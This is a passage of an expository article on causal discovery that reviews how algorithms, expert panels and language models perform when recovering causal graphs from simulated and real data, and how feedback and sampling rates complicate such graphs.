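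In *A Neuroimaging Simulation Framework for Developing and Evaluating Causal AI*, Libert-Scott, Stanley and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 artificial brain scans in which one variable, which could stand for age, changed the volume of one region. PC found the true arrow but added ten false ones. GES, which searches for the equivalence class that best fits the data, also found the true arrow but added five false ones. The false arrows probably appeared because all the regions share one skull, so when one grows its neighbours shrink, which makes their volumes correlated.

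NOTEARS, a newer algorithm that searches by continuous optimisation, returned the true arrow and one false arrow, for an SHD of 1. A blank graph would also have an SHD of 1, because it would miss only the true arrow. The F1 scores differ, at 0.67 for NOTEARS, 0.17 for PC and 0 for the blank graph.

### Variance that grows along the arrows

The variances in simulated data can also reveal the causal order. Suppose that in a chain X₁ → X₂ → X₃, X₁ has variance 1 and each later variable is 1.5 times the one before it plus noise of variance 1. The variances are then 1, 3.25 and 8.3, because each later variable has variance from its cause plus variance from its own noise. Sorting the variables by variance therefore gives the causal order without any causal reasoning.

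Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald (2021), in *Beware of the Simulated DAG!*, call this property varsortability. They define it as the share of directed paths whose end variable has a higher variance than their start variable. A value of 1 means that sorting the variables by variance recovers a causal order, and 0.5 is about chance. Varsortability averaged more than 0.94 in simulations with commonly used settings.

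Some algorithms exploit this even though nobody designed them to. NOTEARS looks for the graph with the smallest total prediction error, counting the full variance of any variable that has no causes in the graph. For the first two variables in the chain, X₁ → X₂ gives an error of 1 + 1 = 2 and X₂ → X₁ gives 3.25 + 0.31 = 3.56, so NOTEARS favors the true direction. As with the equal-variance assumption, the result depends on the units. If X₁ is measured in units a tenth of the size, the errors become 101 and 34, and NOTEARS favors the wrong direction.

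To see how much this mattered, Reisach and colleagues wrote a deliberately naive algorithm that sorts the variables by variance, regresses each one on those before it, and drops the weak predictors. On the usual simulated data, it matched NOTEARS and GOLEM, a similar method. Reisach and colleagues then rescaled every variable to have variance 1, which doesn't change what causes what, and neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM could recover the true DAG or even its equivalence class. Rescaling doesn't affect PC when it tests correlations, because correlations don't depend on units.

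This shortcut isn't available in real data. Varsortability was 0.57 in a set of protein measurements that researchers often use as a test. Variance can also fall along an arrow when both variables are in the same units. For example, a darts player's distance from the board affects how far the dart lands from its target, but the distance from the board may vary much more.

Rescaling still leaves some clues to causal direction. In the chain above, X₁ and X₂ have a correlation of 0.83, while X₂ and X₃ have a correlation of 0.94, because noise makes up a smaller share of the variance further along the chain. Reisach and colleagues found that, even on rescaled data, pointing a chain's arrows towards the stronger correlations beats chance if the simulation draws its coefficients independently. A good score on simulated data is therefore weak evidence that an algorithm will do well on real data,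 unless it also beats simple rules like these.

### Machines with known wiring

One way to avoid such artefacts is to build a physical system and measure it. For *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two computer-controlled devices. One is a tunnel with a coloured light source, two rotating polarisers and several light sensors. The other is a wind tunnel with fans and barometers. They worked out each device's causal graph from physics and checked it with randomised experiments.

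In the light tunnel, GES and an algorithm that also uses interventions recovered the strong, linear effects of the light source on the sensors and on the electric current. Both did poorly on the nonlinear effects of the polariser angles and on the effects of some small extra lights, which only show up when the main light is dim or the polarisers block it. In the wind tunnel, a version of PC for time series called PCMCI+ did about as well as random guessing, even though the data matched the conditions it was designed for.

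These were illustrations with a few algorithms, and the reference graphs are not quite complete. Gamella and colleagues say that their experiments may have missed weak effects, so an algorithm could be marked wrong for reporting a real one. Outside air pressure is also a hidden confounder, since it changes with the weather and affects every barometer. Still, a faulty reference graph is unlikely to explain the wind-tunnel result, because the main effects of a fan on air pressure are not in dispute.

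### Company decisions and company accounts

Most organisations' records are very different from the output of a light tunnel. In *Where Causal Discovery Breaks on Real Data*, Jonnalagedda, Baidya and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on a more typical dataset, CauFin, which follows 2,901 US public companies over 31 quarters. It records 71 types of corporate action, such as plans to exit a business, and 11 items from the companies' accounts, such as revenue and equity.

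Three annotators judged whether each action directly affects each item, meaning without going through any other variable in the dataset. They worked from a written rubric and did not see the financial data. They labelled 222 pairs direct, 429 not direct and 130 uncertain. The study drops the uncertain pairs and scores the other 651.

Each algorithm scores every pair, and the study measures how well those scores rank the direct pairs above the rest using AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen direct pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair that is not direct. A perfect ranking gives 1 and a random one gives 0.5.

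The within-action AUROC compares only pairs that share an action, so an algorithm can't gain or lose by tracking how often companies take each action. The within-target AUROC first ranks each pair against others with the same financial item, which removes any advantage from detecting that some items have many more direct causes than others.

| Method | How it works | Within action | Within target |
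|---|---|---|---|
| Longitudinal LiNGAM | uses non-Gaussian noise | 0.700 | 0.506 |
| PCMCI+ | tests independences over time | 0.650 | 0.548 |
| VAR Granger | asks whether past actions help predict the item | 0.620 | 0.579 |
| NTS-NOTEARS | optimises a nonlinear graph | 0.575 | 0.380 |
| MiTCD | uses a neural network to predict the item | 0.541 | 0.482 |
| DYNOTEARS | optimises a linear graph | 0.528 | 0.501 |
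| Event-triggered average | takes the mean change after an action | 0.646 | 0.571 |
| Cross-correlation | correlates actions with later values of the item | 0.824 | 0.643 |

Cross-correlation does not separate direct effects from indirect ones or from confounding, yet no discovery algorithm beat it on either measure. Its lead is large on the within-action measure but less certain on the within-target measure, where its 90% interval (0.585 to 0.698) overlaps with that of VAR Granger (0.528 to 0.630). Cross-correlation is still not good enough to act on, because an AUROC of 0.643 means that it would rank a direct pair below one that isn't direct more than a third of the time.

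Jonnalagedda and colleagues also shifted the dates of each company's actions by at least five quarters and reran the methods. LiNGAM still scored 0.643 within action, so most of its lead over chance came from which companies act and which items the experts tend to label direct, and little from what happened after the action.

The main reason the algorithms did so badly is probably that many actions are rare. In tests with artificial effects planted in the data, a simple before-and-after comparison needed about 752 occurrences of an action to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a tenth of a standard deviation. Forty of the 71 actions occur less often than that, and they account for 132 of the 222 direct pairs. The comparison detected 31% of direct pairs in the quarter of pairs with the rarest actions and 80% in the quarter with the most common ones.

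The accounts also contain extreme values. Even after the researchers capped them, the top 1% of rows carried between 27% and 76% of each item's sum of squares, so a few hundred company-quarters can dominate a regression. Five of the 11 items barely change from one quarter to the next relative to their level, so they are hard to distinguish from random walks, and the 89,931 rows hold much less information than the same number of independent rows would. Companies also tend to take several actions in the same quarter. The median action shares its quarter with another action 89% of the time, and no algorithm can separate the effects of two actions that always occur together.

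A further test suggests that better algorithms might not have been enough. Discovery algorithms have to work out which variables to control for, but the researchers instead took these variables from the experts' graph. If the graph is correct and complete, controlling for an item's other direct causes should remove its association with actions that don't affect it directly and keep its association with those that do, which should improve the ranking. Instead, the within-action AUROC fell from 0.647 to 0.533 for items that measure a flow over the quarter, such as revenue.

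Two things went wrong. The direct effects shrank to about half their size, mostly because actions in the same quarter absorbed part of each other's association. Between 64% and 83% of the detectable associations that should have vanished remained, depending on how the researchers measured the items. The experts may have missed some causes, hidden confounders may exist, or the tests may be too crude. Jonnalagedda and colleagues don't claim the task is impossible.

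The reference graph is also open to question. It records judgements about whether an accounting mechanism exists, and the three annotators agreed unanimously on only 95 of the 222 direct pairs. A rule that ignores the financial data and scores each pair by how often the experts labelled the same item direct for other actions gets 0.860 within action, higher than any method in the table, which is a reason to give the within-target figures more weight. Some algorithms also ran in restricted form. PCMCI+ was too slow to tune and could control for at most two variables at a time. The researchers chose the other algorithms' settings using the experts' labels, an advantage those algorithms wouldn't have in practice.

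### Gene networks

Biologists can get around rare actions by running experiments. With the gene-editing tool CRISPR, they can suppress one gene at a time and measure how the activity of other genes changes in thousands of single cells. *A large-scale benchmark for network inference from single-cell perturbation data* (Chevalley, Roohani and colleagues, 2025) introduces CausalBench, a test built from such experiments. Nobody knows the true network, so CausalBench checks the arrows an algorithm reports against biological annotations and the measured effects of suppressing genes.

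On the CausalBench data, methods that used the interventional data did no better than methods that ignored it, and many did not scale to the number of genes. Interventions do help a lot in simulations, and in theory they should, because they can reveal causal directions that observational data cannot determine.

*The CausalBench Challenge* (Chevalley and colleagues, 2025) reports that the winning entries in a later contest improved significantly on the earlier methods. One of the strongest, Mean Difference, compares a gene's average activity in cells with and without the intervention, and doesn't try to work out whether the effect is direct. That may be all a drug developer needs when choosing which of the tested genes to target, but the method can't predict the effect of suppressing a gene that nobody has suppressed. *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* describes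 a possible remedy, which is to use a model to predict the results of the missing experiments. The contest's best methods missed fewer connections when they were given these predictions.

*Comparison of interventional causal structure learning algorithms for gene regulatory network inference* (Sprengel and Velten, 2026) examines why algorithms do worse on real data than in simulation. With ten simulated genes, interventions on all of them and no measurement noise, two causal algorithms, AVICI and DCDI, scored 0.92 and 0.90 on a version of F1 that gives more weight to precision. Mean Difference scored 0.80, partly because it reports indirect effects as arrows. With 40 genes and realistic noise, the causal algorithms scored lower than Mean Difference.

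On real melanoma cells, Mean Difference again scored best. The comparison favours it, since the main scores reward arrows along which activity changes, and Mean Difference measures that change. The methods also disagreed with each other. With all 221 genes, no two methods shared more than 4.8% of their combined arrows, so at most one of them can have been close to the truth.

### Models trained on simulated graphs

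The newest discovery algorithms are neural networks that learn from examples. Researchers simulate a very large number of datasets with known graphs and train a network to predict the graph from the data. The trained network can then produce a graph for a new dataset in a single pass, without a search. AVICI works this way, and so does *FoundCause* (Blöbaum, Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan, 2026), which was trained only on simulated data. FoundCause also estimates the probability that each pair of variables has a hidden common cause.

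One of FoundCause's best results is on real data. On 102 pairs of variables whose causal direction is known, it got 78 right (76.5%), while the next best model got 69. Since X → Y and Y → X are Markov equivalent, the network must be using the shapes of the distributions. When Blöbaum and colleagues gave less weight to pairs that come from the same source, its accuracy fell to 68.4%, slightly below that of an older method designed for pairs.

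Across 14 real and partly simulated datasets with more variables, FoundCause had the highest average F1, 0.531, compared with 0.516 for the best classical method. FoundCause ranked first on only three of the 14 datasets.

Pretrained models are hard to test fairly because the test data may resemble their training data. To address this, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) created 1,200 new SCMs for *CausalArena* and are withholding half from publication for now. The full set has 1,000 ordinary simulations, 100 models of everyday processes, such as how wildfire smoke affects indoor air and people's symptoms, and 100 models that use scientific formulas. They ran 18 methods on 1,000 rows of observational data from each SCM.

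FoundCause led in all three groups, with average F1 scores of 0.62, 0.63 and 0.52. The ranking of the other methods varied between groups. LiNGAM came last on the ordinary simulations but beat several methods on the scientific formulas. Rankings also depended on the score used. On the ordinary simulations, GIES, a version of GES that can use interventions, had a much better F1 than NOTEARS (0.48 against 0.28) but a worse SHD (124 against 104). A control method that put the variables in random order had the same F1 as NOTEARS.

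Li and colleagues then tried the same methods on 13 public datasets with published graphs, and FoundCause's score fell to 0.21. Another pretrained model, CDFM, scored highest at 0.39. The graphs come from experts or experiments and may contain mistakes, and scores varied widely between datasets. Even so, FoundCause's 0.21 is hard to reconcile with the 0.531 that Blöbaum and colleagues reported. The two collections of datasets only partly overlap, and Blöbaum and colleagues averaged FoundCause over ten runs and pruned its output, which they did not do for the other methods. Neither average tells a user how well FoundCause will do on a new dataset.

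More data would not have closed the gap. In a separate test on simulations with 30 variables, FoundCause's F1 rose from 0.43 with 100 rows to 0.64 with 1,000, but only to 0.66 with 10,000.

### What the successes have in common

The algorithms did best when effects were strong relative to the noise and there were few variables, as with the main light in the light tunnel or the ten simulated genes. In simulation, intervening on every variable helped if there were enough samples. DCDI and AVICI needed several thousand to become competitive. Algorithms also did fairly well on the cause–effect pairs, where one of two variables is known to cause the other and the only question is which one is the cause.

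Jonnalagedda and colleagues point out that most real systems with known graphs have continuous variables, frequent measurements and mechanisms that don't change over time. Business and medical records often have none of these, so an algorithm's success on a river network or an industrial process may be little evidence that it will work on hospital records.

Before running a discovery algorithm, a hospital can count how often doctors use each treatment, see which treatments they usually give together, and check whether a few extreme patients dominate the totals. If a treatment is too rare for a simple comparison to detect a plausible effect, a discovery algorithm is unlikely to find that effect either. Passing these checks doesn't show that the graph is right, because they can't detect a hidden confounder.

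### Good graphs with bad effects

Even a high graph score would not guarantee a good decision, because SHD and F1 count every arrow equally. Reversing the arrow between stone size and treatment turns the stone-size graph into the blood-pressure graph, which changes the recommended treatment from A to B but gives an SHD of only 1. In a graph with 40 arrows, F1 would still be 0.975 if this were the only mistake.

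A graph can also score badly but still give the right effects. Suppose ten variables form a chain with nine arrows, and an algorithm gets the order right but draws an arrow from every variable to every later one. Its graph has 45 arrows, 36 of them false, so the SHD is 36 and the F1 is 0.33. But the direct causes this graph gives for any variable X include all of X's true causes and nothing that X affects. With enough data and no hidden confounders, controlling for them gives the correct effect of X on any later variable. Reisach and colleagues note more generally that the causal order is enough to estimate the effects of interventions. For this reason, some scores count wrong effects instead of wrong arrows.

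SHD and F1 also don't measure how well an algorithm detects hidden confounders when they only compare arrows. Blöbaum and colleagues retrained FoundCause without the part that detects hidden common causes. The smaller model could no longer identify hidden confounders, but its average F1 rose from 0.531 to 0.571. Even the full model detected them unreliably. When the researchers hid 15% of the variables in each of the 14 datasets, it identified the confounded pairs with an F1 of only 0.087.

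## Can experts or language models supply the graph instead?

No algorithm can tell from the kidney-stone table whether Z influenced the choice of treatment or resulted from it. A surgeon who knows that Z is stone size can answer at once. Researchers often build causal graphs from this kind of knowledge, which they take from published studies, people who work in the system or, more recently, large language models (LLMs).

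People and LLMs both make mistakes and often disagree. They are also better at naming causes than at ruling them out, which is a problem because a graph's strongest assumptions are its missing arrows.

### A workshop on online consultations

Rodrigues, Kreif and colleagues (2022), in *Reflection on modern methods*, describe building a graph with 20 people who knew the system at first hand. The graph concerned what happens when English general practices offer online consultations, in which patients and staff write to each other instead of talking. The participants were three patients, six health workers, six researchers, three NHS commissioners and two people from industry. They met online for two and a half hours and split into three groups.

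In the first half-hour session, each group listed the outcomes that online consultations might affect and the factors that determine who uses them. In the second, each group picked one outcome and looked for confounders. Participants found it hard to draw a graph themselves, so a facilitator drew while they talked. One group chose the use of hospital services as its outcome. The research team separately drew a graph for the same question from published studies.

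Neither graph included all 15 confounders. Seven appeared in both, including the patient's age, income and health. Six appeared only in the researchers' graph, such as the patient's gender and the number of patients per provider. The other two, the patient's English proficiency and comfort with digital technology, came only from the workshop.

The final graph kept all 15 variables, and the adjustment set included them all. This guards against missing a confounder, but it is safe only if none of the 15 is also a variable that shouldn't be adjusted for, such as a mediator. One of them is the waiting time for other kinds of appointment. Long waits may lead patients to consult online, which would make waiting time a confounder. But if online consultations free up appointments, waiting time is also a mediator, and controlling for it would hide part of the benefit, as with blood pressure in the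 kidney-stone figures. To avoid this, the analyst would need waiting times from before the practice introduced the online system.

It is hard to say how closely the final graph reflects the participants' views. The researchers who drew the literature graph also turned the workshop discussions into a graph and merged the two. They emailed the participants the results to check but received few replies.

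### Why ruling out an arrow is harder

The facilitators had planned to begin the second session with an arrow between every pair of variables and ask which arrows the group could rule out. Instead, the group discussed which confounders to add, and the researchers had to fill in many of the remaining relations afterwards.

One reason is that including an arrow is easier to justify than leaving it out. According to *How to use directed acyclic graphs* (Feeney, Hartwig and Davies, 2025), an arrow implies that changing the first variable would change the second for at least one person in the population. A nurse who remembers one such patient can defend an arrow. To defend leaving it out, she has to believe that no such patient exists and that no mechanism she hasn't thought of connects the two variables directly. Few people have experience that would justify this belief.

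There are also too many pairs of variables for experts to consider each one. Lin, Wei and colleagues (2026) say in *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* that experts typically find it easier to list the relations they know than to go through all the implausible ones. The workshop's 15 confounders, the treatment and the outcome make 136 pairs, so a half-hour session would leave about 13 seconds for each.

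A missing arrow in an expert's graph may therefore mean that the expert rejected it or that nobody thought of it, and the adjustment formula treats both cases as a rejection. The problem gets worse as graphs grow. Lin and colleagues cite a network of 394 variables that researchers built in 2018 from the judgements of roughly 100 people. It has more than 77,000 pairs of variables, so most of its missing arrows are probably ones that nobody considered.

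It may be better to ask experts only for the causal order. People can often say that one thing happens before another even when they can't say whether it has a direct effect. The analyst can then draw every arrow that fits the order and delete only those an expert is willing to argue against. If the order is right and there are no hidden confounders, the extra arrows do not bias the estimated effects. But the analyst has to control for more variables, which makes the estimates noisier and requires patients on each treatment in many more subgroups.

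### What researchers publish

Journal articles rarely report any debate about which arrows to leave out. *Use of directed acyclic graphs (DAGs) to identify confounders* (Tennant, Murray et al., 2020) reviewed 234 health articles from 1999 to 2017 that reported using a DAG. Only 62% made the graph available, about half gave the adjustment set it implied, and 21% stated the causal effect of interest.

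The typical graph had 12 variables and 29 arrows. Twelve variables make 66 pairs, so 37 pairs had no arrow, and a missing arrow means no direct effect in either direction. Of the 144 articles that showed a graph, eight cited evidence for at least one arrow. None of the articles reported checking the graph against the data, although missing arrows often imply independences that can be tested.

A more recent review, *Construction and Application of Directed Acyclic Graphs in Leading Medical Journals* (Deng and Du, 2026), examined 72 graphs from *NEJM*, *The Lancet*, *JAMA* and *The BMJ*. For 70% of them, the article did not say what evidence supported the arrows. For 54%, the researchers adjusted for different variables than their own graph indicated. Some left out a confounder, usually because they had no data on it, and others added variables that the graph gave no reason to control for.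 Deng and Du did not measure how much these departures changed the results, but in such cases even a carefully drawn graph does not justify the published estimate.

### How far people disagree

Lin and colleagues asked 20 people about Asia, a textbook network of eight variables and eight arrows for diagnosing lung disease. The participants read descriptions of the variables and judged them pair by pair without seeing the graph. Some were confident about almost every pair, while others were confident about only some. The participants broadly agreed on a few pairs but agreed very little on others. Careful instructions don't eliminate disagreement, since CauFin's annotators had a written rubric and agreed unanimously on only 95 of 222 direct pairs.

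Disagreement about the graph does not always change the answer. *What can be learned when multiple analysts arrive at different estimates* (Rohrer, Davey Smith and Munafò, 2025) discusses a study by Kowall and colleagues in which several teams used the same survey to ask whether marital status influences cardiovascular disease. Some teams adjusted for nothing, and others for a long list of variables that included self-rated health. Their reasons ranged from a causal graph to gut feeling to none. Yet the choice of adjustment set made little difference to the estimates.

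Rohrer and colleagues' hopeful explanation is that there is little confounding, and their gloomy one is that there is so much that even the longest list doesn't capture it. We can't tell which is right from the teams' agreement, because they could all have missed the same confounder.

The study design did reverse the result. Never-married people had a lower risk of disease in snapshots of the population and a higher risk when teams followed people over time. One possible reason is that never-married men are more likely to die after a cardiovascular incident, so a snapshot misses those who died. Survival is then a collider, because marital status and disease both affect it, and a survey of living people automatically controls for it. A team that asks its experts only for confounders will not find this collider. Only three of the 72 graphs that Deng and Du examined showed a collider.

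### Three experts and a cycle

When experts disagree, *Aggregating Causal Judgments* (Bradley, Dietrich and List, 2014) shows that a majority vote on each arrow can produce a cycle, even if no expert's own graph contains one. In its example, an aid agency consults three experts about crop yields (A), famine (B) and political conflict (C). Expert 1 thinks that poor yields cause famine, which causes conflict. Expert 2 thinks that famine causes conflict, which reduces yields. Expert 3 thinks that conflict reduces yields, which causes famine. The arrows A → B, B → C and C → A each win two votes to one, and together they form a cycle.

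| | A → B | B → C | C → A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 (A → B → C) | yes | yes | no |
| Expert 2 (B → C → A) | no | yes | yes |
| Expert 3 (C → A → B) | yes | no | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | yes |

Each arrow wins by two votes to one, and together the three arrows form a cycle. None of the experts believes in a cycle, and the agency cannot use the result as a DAG.

Majority voting is not the only rule with this kind of problem. Bradley and colleagues prove that, with three or more variables, no rule for combining graphs can meet all of these conditions:

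- It accepts any combination of acyclic graphs that the experts might hold.
- It always produces an acyclic graph.
- Its verdict on an arrow depends only on what the experts think about that arrow, and it treats "yes" and "no" alike.
- There is no single expert whose graph it always adopts.

The most natural solution is to give up the first condition. If the experts agree on the order in which things happen, and accept that causes come before their effects, then every arrow points forward in time and no vote can create a cycle. This may also resolve the famine dispute. A famine this year may lead to conflict, which damages next year's harvest and causes another famine. The three experts could all be right about different periods, and a graph with separate variables for each year could include all their arrows. Majority voting also avoids cycles if the experts can be lined up so that, for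 every arrow, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the number of experts is odd, the result is the middle expert's graph.

Another option is to require more than a simple majority for each arrow. With m variables, a cycle is impossible if every arrow has the support of more than (m − 1)/m of the experts. For a typical published graph with 12 variables, a panel of 20 would need at least 19 votes for each arrow. But an arrow with 18 votes would be left out, so the panel's graph would rule out a direct effect that 90% of its members believe in.

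The agency could also vote on the arrows one at a time and skip any that would complete a cycle. It ends up with Expert 1's graph if it starts with A → B and B → C, and with Expert 2's if it starts with B → C and C → A, so whoever sets the voting order can choose whose graph is adopted. Another rule picks the acyclic graph with the fewest total disagreements with the experts, but here all three experts' graphs tie with four disagreements each. The last resort is to let one trusted expert decide the graph and consult the others only about probabilities.

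Averaging the experts' probabilities without discussing graphs doesn't avoid the difficulty. Suppose two experts agree that drought and political instability are independent, but one gives each a probability of 20% and the other gives each 60%. Their probabilities for both happening are 4% and 36%, which average 20%. But the averaged probabilities of drought and instability are 40% each, so if the two were independent, the chance of both would be 16%. The averaged probabilities therefore make drought and instability dependent, which both experts reject, and a graph based on them would wrongly connect the two. For this reason, Bradley and colleagues recommend settling the graph before the probabilities.

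In *Combining Experts' Causal Judgments*, Alrajeh, Chockler and Halpern propose merging experts' models only where they are compatible. Roughly, two models are compatible if, for each variable they share, one model's account of its causes is a more detailed version of the other's. Where models conflict, the decision-maker gives each a probability that reflects how reliable its expert is, and works out how likely each action is to succeed. If the aid agency trusts its three experts equally, the chance that raising crop yields would reduce famine is two in three, because Experts 1 and 3 both have an arrow from yields to famine. The chance that reducing conflict would help is one in three, so the agency can compare the two policies without agreeing on a graph.

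Guides for researchers give similar advice. Feeney and colleagues suggest revising a graph with more experts until the experts agree or, if they still disagree, using the rival graphs to see how much the results change. In *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* (2024), Bulbulia recommends reporting several graphs and running a separate analysis for each.

### Asking a language model

A panel of experts is expensive to assemble, while an LLM can answer in seconds. The simplest method is to name two variables and ask the LLM whether either causes the other. This gets slow for large graphs, since 76 variables make 2,850 pairs. Some researchers ask for the whole graph in a few long answers instead. Others run the PC algorithm first and use the LLM only to direct the lines that PC leaves undirected. That takes fewer questions, but it keeps PC's mistakes. A wrong direction on one line can also force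 wrong directions on others.

Emre Kıcıman and colleagues made a case for LLMs in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (2024). LLMs are attractive mainly because they use the names of the variables, which discovery algorithms ignore. Renaming a column from "Z" to "stone size" doesn't change PC's output. But the name provides the information that the kidney-stone table lacks, and an LLM may be able to use it to choose between graphs that fit the data equally well.

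Critics object that an LLM may only be repeating what its training text said about causes. Repeated text can still be correct, as when a medical student repeats a textbook's advice that large stones call for open surgery. Repetition becomes a problem when the text is wrong or the local system is unusual. An LLM's training text may include many papers saying that doctors choose a treatment by stone size, but the LLM cannot infer from them that in one hospital the choice depended on which surgeon was on duty.

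Repetition also makes LLMs hard to test, because the standard test graphs have been public for decades and may be in the training data. A fairer test uses a new system whose variables have ordinary names. Renaming the variables in a standard graph to A, B and C would prevent a model from reciting the answer, but it would also prevent the model from using the knowledge that makes it useful. *From Guess2Graph* (Hiremath, Janzing and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that LLMs do poorly in domains unlike their training data, give different answers when the prompt changes, and are badly calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence is a poor guide to how often they are right.

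In *CauTion*, Peng, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of using LLMs on six published networks, with 5,000 simulated rows of data for each. The table gives the SHD (lower is better) of three methods. The LLM-only method gets the graph from Claude Sonnet 4.6 without using the data. GES uses only the data. CauTion combines the same LLM with three algorithms. A graph with no arrows would have an SHD equal to the number of arrows in the true graph.

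| Network | Variables | True arrows | LLM only | GES | CauTion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 5 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Insurance | 27 | 52 | 25 | 22 | 13 |
| Water | 32 | 66 | 54 | 47 | 39 |
| Alarm | 37 | 46 | 44 | 8 | 5 |
| Barley | 48 | 84 | 121 | 54 | 43 |
| Win95pts | 76 | 112 | 147 | 40 | 28 |

On its own, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was perfect on the smallest network and worse than a blank graph on the two largest. It was barely better than a blank graph on Alarm, a medical monitoring network public since 1989, so it can't simply have been reproducing the published arrows. The choice of LLM mattered a lot. On Barley, the LLM-only method had an SHD of 100 with Qwen3-8B and 459 with DeepSeek-V3.2. All six models Peng and colleagues tried did worse than a blank graph on that network.

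Part of the problem is that the model has to judge many relations at once, and stronger models may do better. Data also helped. When Peng and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correlations between the variables and asked for the graph in one answer, its graphs had an SHD of 16 on Alarm and 78 on Win95pts.

### What one wrong claim can do

Researchers usually impose expert knowledge on an algorithm as a constraint, requiring some arrows and forbidding others. Hiremath and colleagues show that a single false expert belief can then ruin the result.

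Suppose that smoking causes bronchitis, lung cancer and heart disease, and that nothing else connects the three diseases. An expert wrongly says that smoking is unrelated to all of them, so the analyst forbids lines between smoking and the diseases. As with outdoor cold in the two-room house, PC never controls for smoking once its lines are gone, so it keeps a false line between every pair of diseases. The graph is wrong about all six pairs of variables, even with unlimited data and perfect tests, and a health department that used it would see no reason to discourage smoking.

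Softer constraints, which add a bonus to graphs that the expert favors, also have problems. Hiremath and colleagues point out that the score for fitting the data grows with the sample size, while the bonus does not. The bonus's weight relative to the data therefore depends on the number of rows. However many rows there are, the choice between graphs in the same Markov equivalence class depends only on the expert's opinion.

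Guess2Graph uses the expert only to decide which tests to run first. Removing false lines early helps because each extra neighbour gives PC more tests to run, and each test of a true line is another chance to delete it by mistake. Guess2Graph therefore starts with the lines that the expert thinks are false, but it deletes a line only if a test finds no dependence. With enough data, it reaches the same result as PC however bad the expert is, if PC's usual assumptions hold.

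One version, gPC-Guess, also has a guarantee for small samples. If the expert is right about more than half the pairs, gPC-Guess is at least as likely to find all the correct lines as the same algorithm testing lines in random order. The proof assumes that the expert's errors on different pairs are independent, which may not be true of real experts. A single false belief can cause several errors, such as the three in the smoking example.

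Hiremath and colleagues tested gPC-Guess with guesses from Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 rows of measurements of 11 proteins. The guesses improved the method's F1 score for lines by about 15%, and the method beat those that used no expert by roughly 10 percentage points. The reference graph dates from 2005, so it may have been in Claude's training data. In further tests, the benefit shrank as the sample grew, and simulated experts who did worse than chance lowered F1 by about 8%.

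This safety limits how Guess2Graph can use expert knowledge. It uses the expert to find the lines, but the tests still determine the direction of the arrows, so it would not use a surgeon's knowledge that stone size comes before treatment.

### When to trust the model

CauTion lets an LLM decide directions, but only where the algorithms disagree and the LLM seems reliable enough. It first runs PC, GES and a third algorithm, CaMML, and accepts their answer for every pair on which all three agree. On Win95pts they agreed on 96.6% of pairs, and 99.6% of those answers were right. These figures are less impressive given that about 96% of the pairs in that network have no arrow, and it is usually easy to agree that two variables are unconnected.

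CauTion then estimates how far to trust the LLM by asking it about 30 of the agreed pairs, treating the algorithms' verdict as the correct answer. It asks about each direction twice, with the variables in opposite orders, and ignores the answer if the two replies conflict. It also estimates each algorithm's accuracy by comparing it with the other two. If a is the LLM's estimated accuracy and b is the algorithms', the LLM's share of the vote on a disputed pair is

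(a − 0.5)³ / [(a − 0.5)³ + (b − 0.5)³]

If the LLM is 80% accurate and the three algorithms are 70% accurate, the LLM gets 77% of the vote and can overrule all three. If the accuracies are swapped, it gets 23%. A two-to-one majority among equally accurate algorithms then wins regardless of the LLM's answer, so CauTion doesn't query the LLM.

CauTion had the lowest or joint lowest SHD on all six networks, and its results changed little when Peng and colleagues used weaker LLMs. It also came first or joint first on Airport, a 15-variable network they built for the study, so its success isn't limited to graphs an LLM might have memorised.

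The simulated data came from the reference graphs themselves, which made the test easier for the algorithms, but many of the effects would still have been wrong. Peng and colleagues also report the structural intervention distance, which counts the ordered pairs of variables for which a graph gives the wrong effect. CauTion's distance was 38 out of a possible 1,332 on Alarm, but 743 out of 2,256, or about a third, on Barley.

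CauTion's weakest step is estimating how much to trust the LLM. It assumes that the LLM is as accurate on the disputed pairs as on the agreed ones, but the disputed pairs are probably harder. When Peng and colleagues let the LLM settle every dispute alone, the results on Alarm and Win95pts were worse than those from a simple majority vote of the algorithms.

The algorithms can also agree on a wrong answer. In the house whose boiler exactly offsets the weather, all three would probably find no connection between outdoor cold and indoor temperature, since a graph without that arrow fits the data just as well and is simpler. If an LLM correctly answered that cold weather cools houses, CauTion would count the answer as an error and trust the LLM less on every other pair. It would also leave out the arrow, regardless of the LLM's answer.

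## Do complex systems have a single causal graph to find?

Using discovery algorithms, experts or language models to find a causal graph assumes that the graph already exists. This assumption is reasonable for the kidney-stone patients, because stone size either influenced the choice of operation or didn't. It is less clearly reasonable for a market in which price and demand affect each other, or for a variable such as total cholesterol, which a diet can raise in harmful or harmless ways. Such a system may have a different graph for each choice of variables, time scale and action, and may have no graph for some choices.

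### Price and demand

Suppose a shop sets each week's price according to last week's demand, and customers decide how much to buy according to last week's price. As an invented example,

Pₜ = 5 + 0.25·Dₜ₋₁,  Dₜ = 100 − 2·Pₜ₋₁

where P is the price in pounds and D is the number of units that customers want. Without the time subscripts, the graph has arrows in both directions. With them it is a DAG, like the famine graph with separate variables for each year. Bongers, Forré and colleagues (2021), in *Foundations of Structural Causal Models with Cycles and Latent Variables*, note that this is typical of feedback. The underlying process is acyclic over time, and cycles appear when somebody approximates it or describes only its equilibrium, the state in which it comes to rest.

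Here the equilibrium is a price of £20 and a demand of 60. If the shop charges £24 for a single week, demand falls to 52 the next week and the price drops to £18 the week after. Demand then rises to 64, and the swings die away. If the shop keeps the price at £24, demand stays at 52. So the effect of "raise the price to £24" depends on how long the rise lasts, and a graph without time subscripts doesn't distinguish the two cases.

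Unrolling the loop requires data recorded at least as often as the variables respond. Suppose the shop's database keeps only every second week. Substituting one equation into the other gives

Pₜ₊₂ = 30 − 0.5·Pₜ,  Dₜ₊₂ = 90 − 0.5·Dₜ

Price now seems to depend only on past prices, and demand only on past demand. If each equation also had its own independent noise, the two recorded series would be unrelated, and an algorithm would infer that price has no effect on demand. More generally, data sampled more slowly than the underlying process can mislead us about the true causal connections (*Causal Discovery from Subsampled Time Series Data by Constraint Optimization*, 2016).

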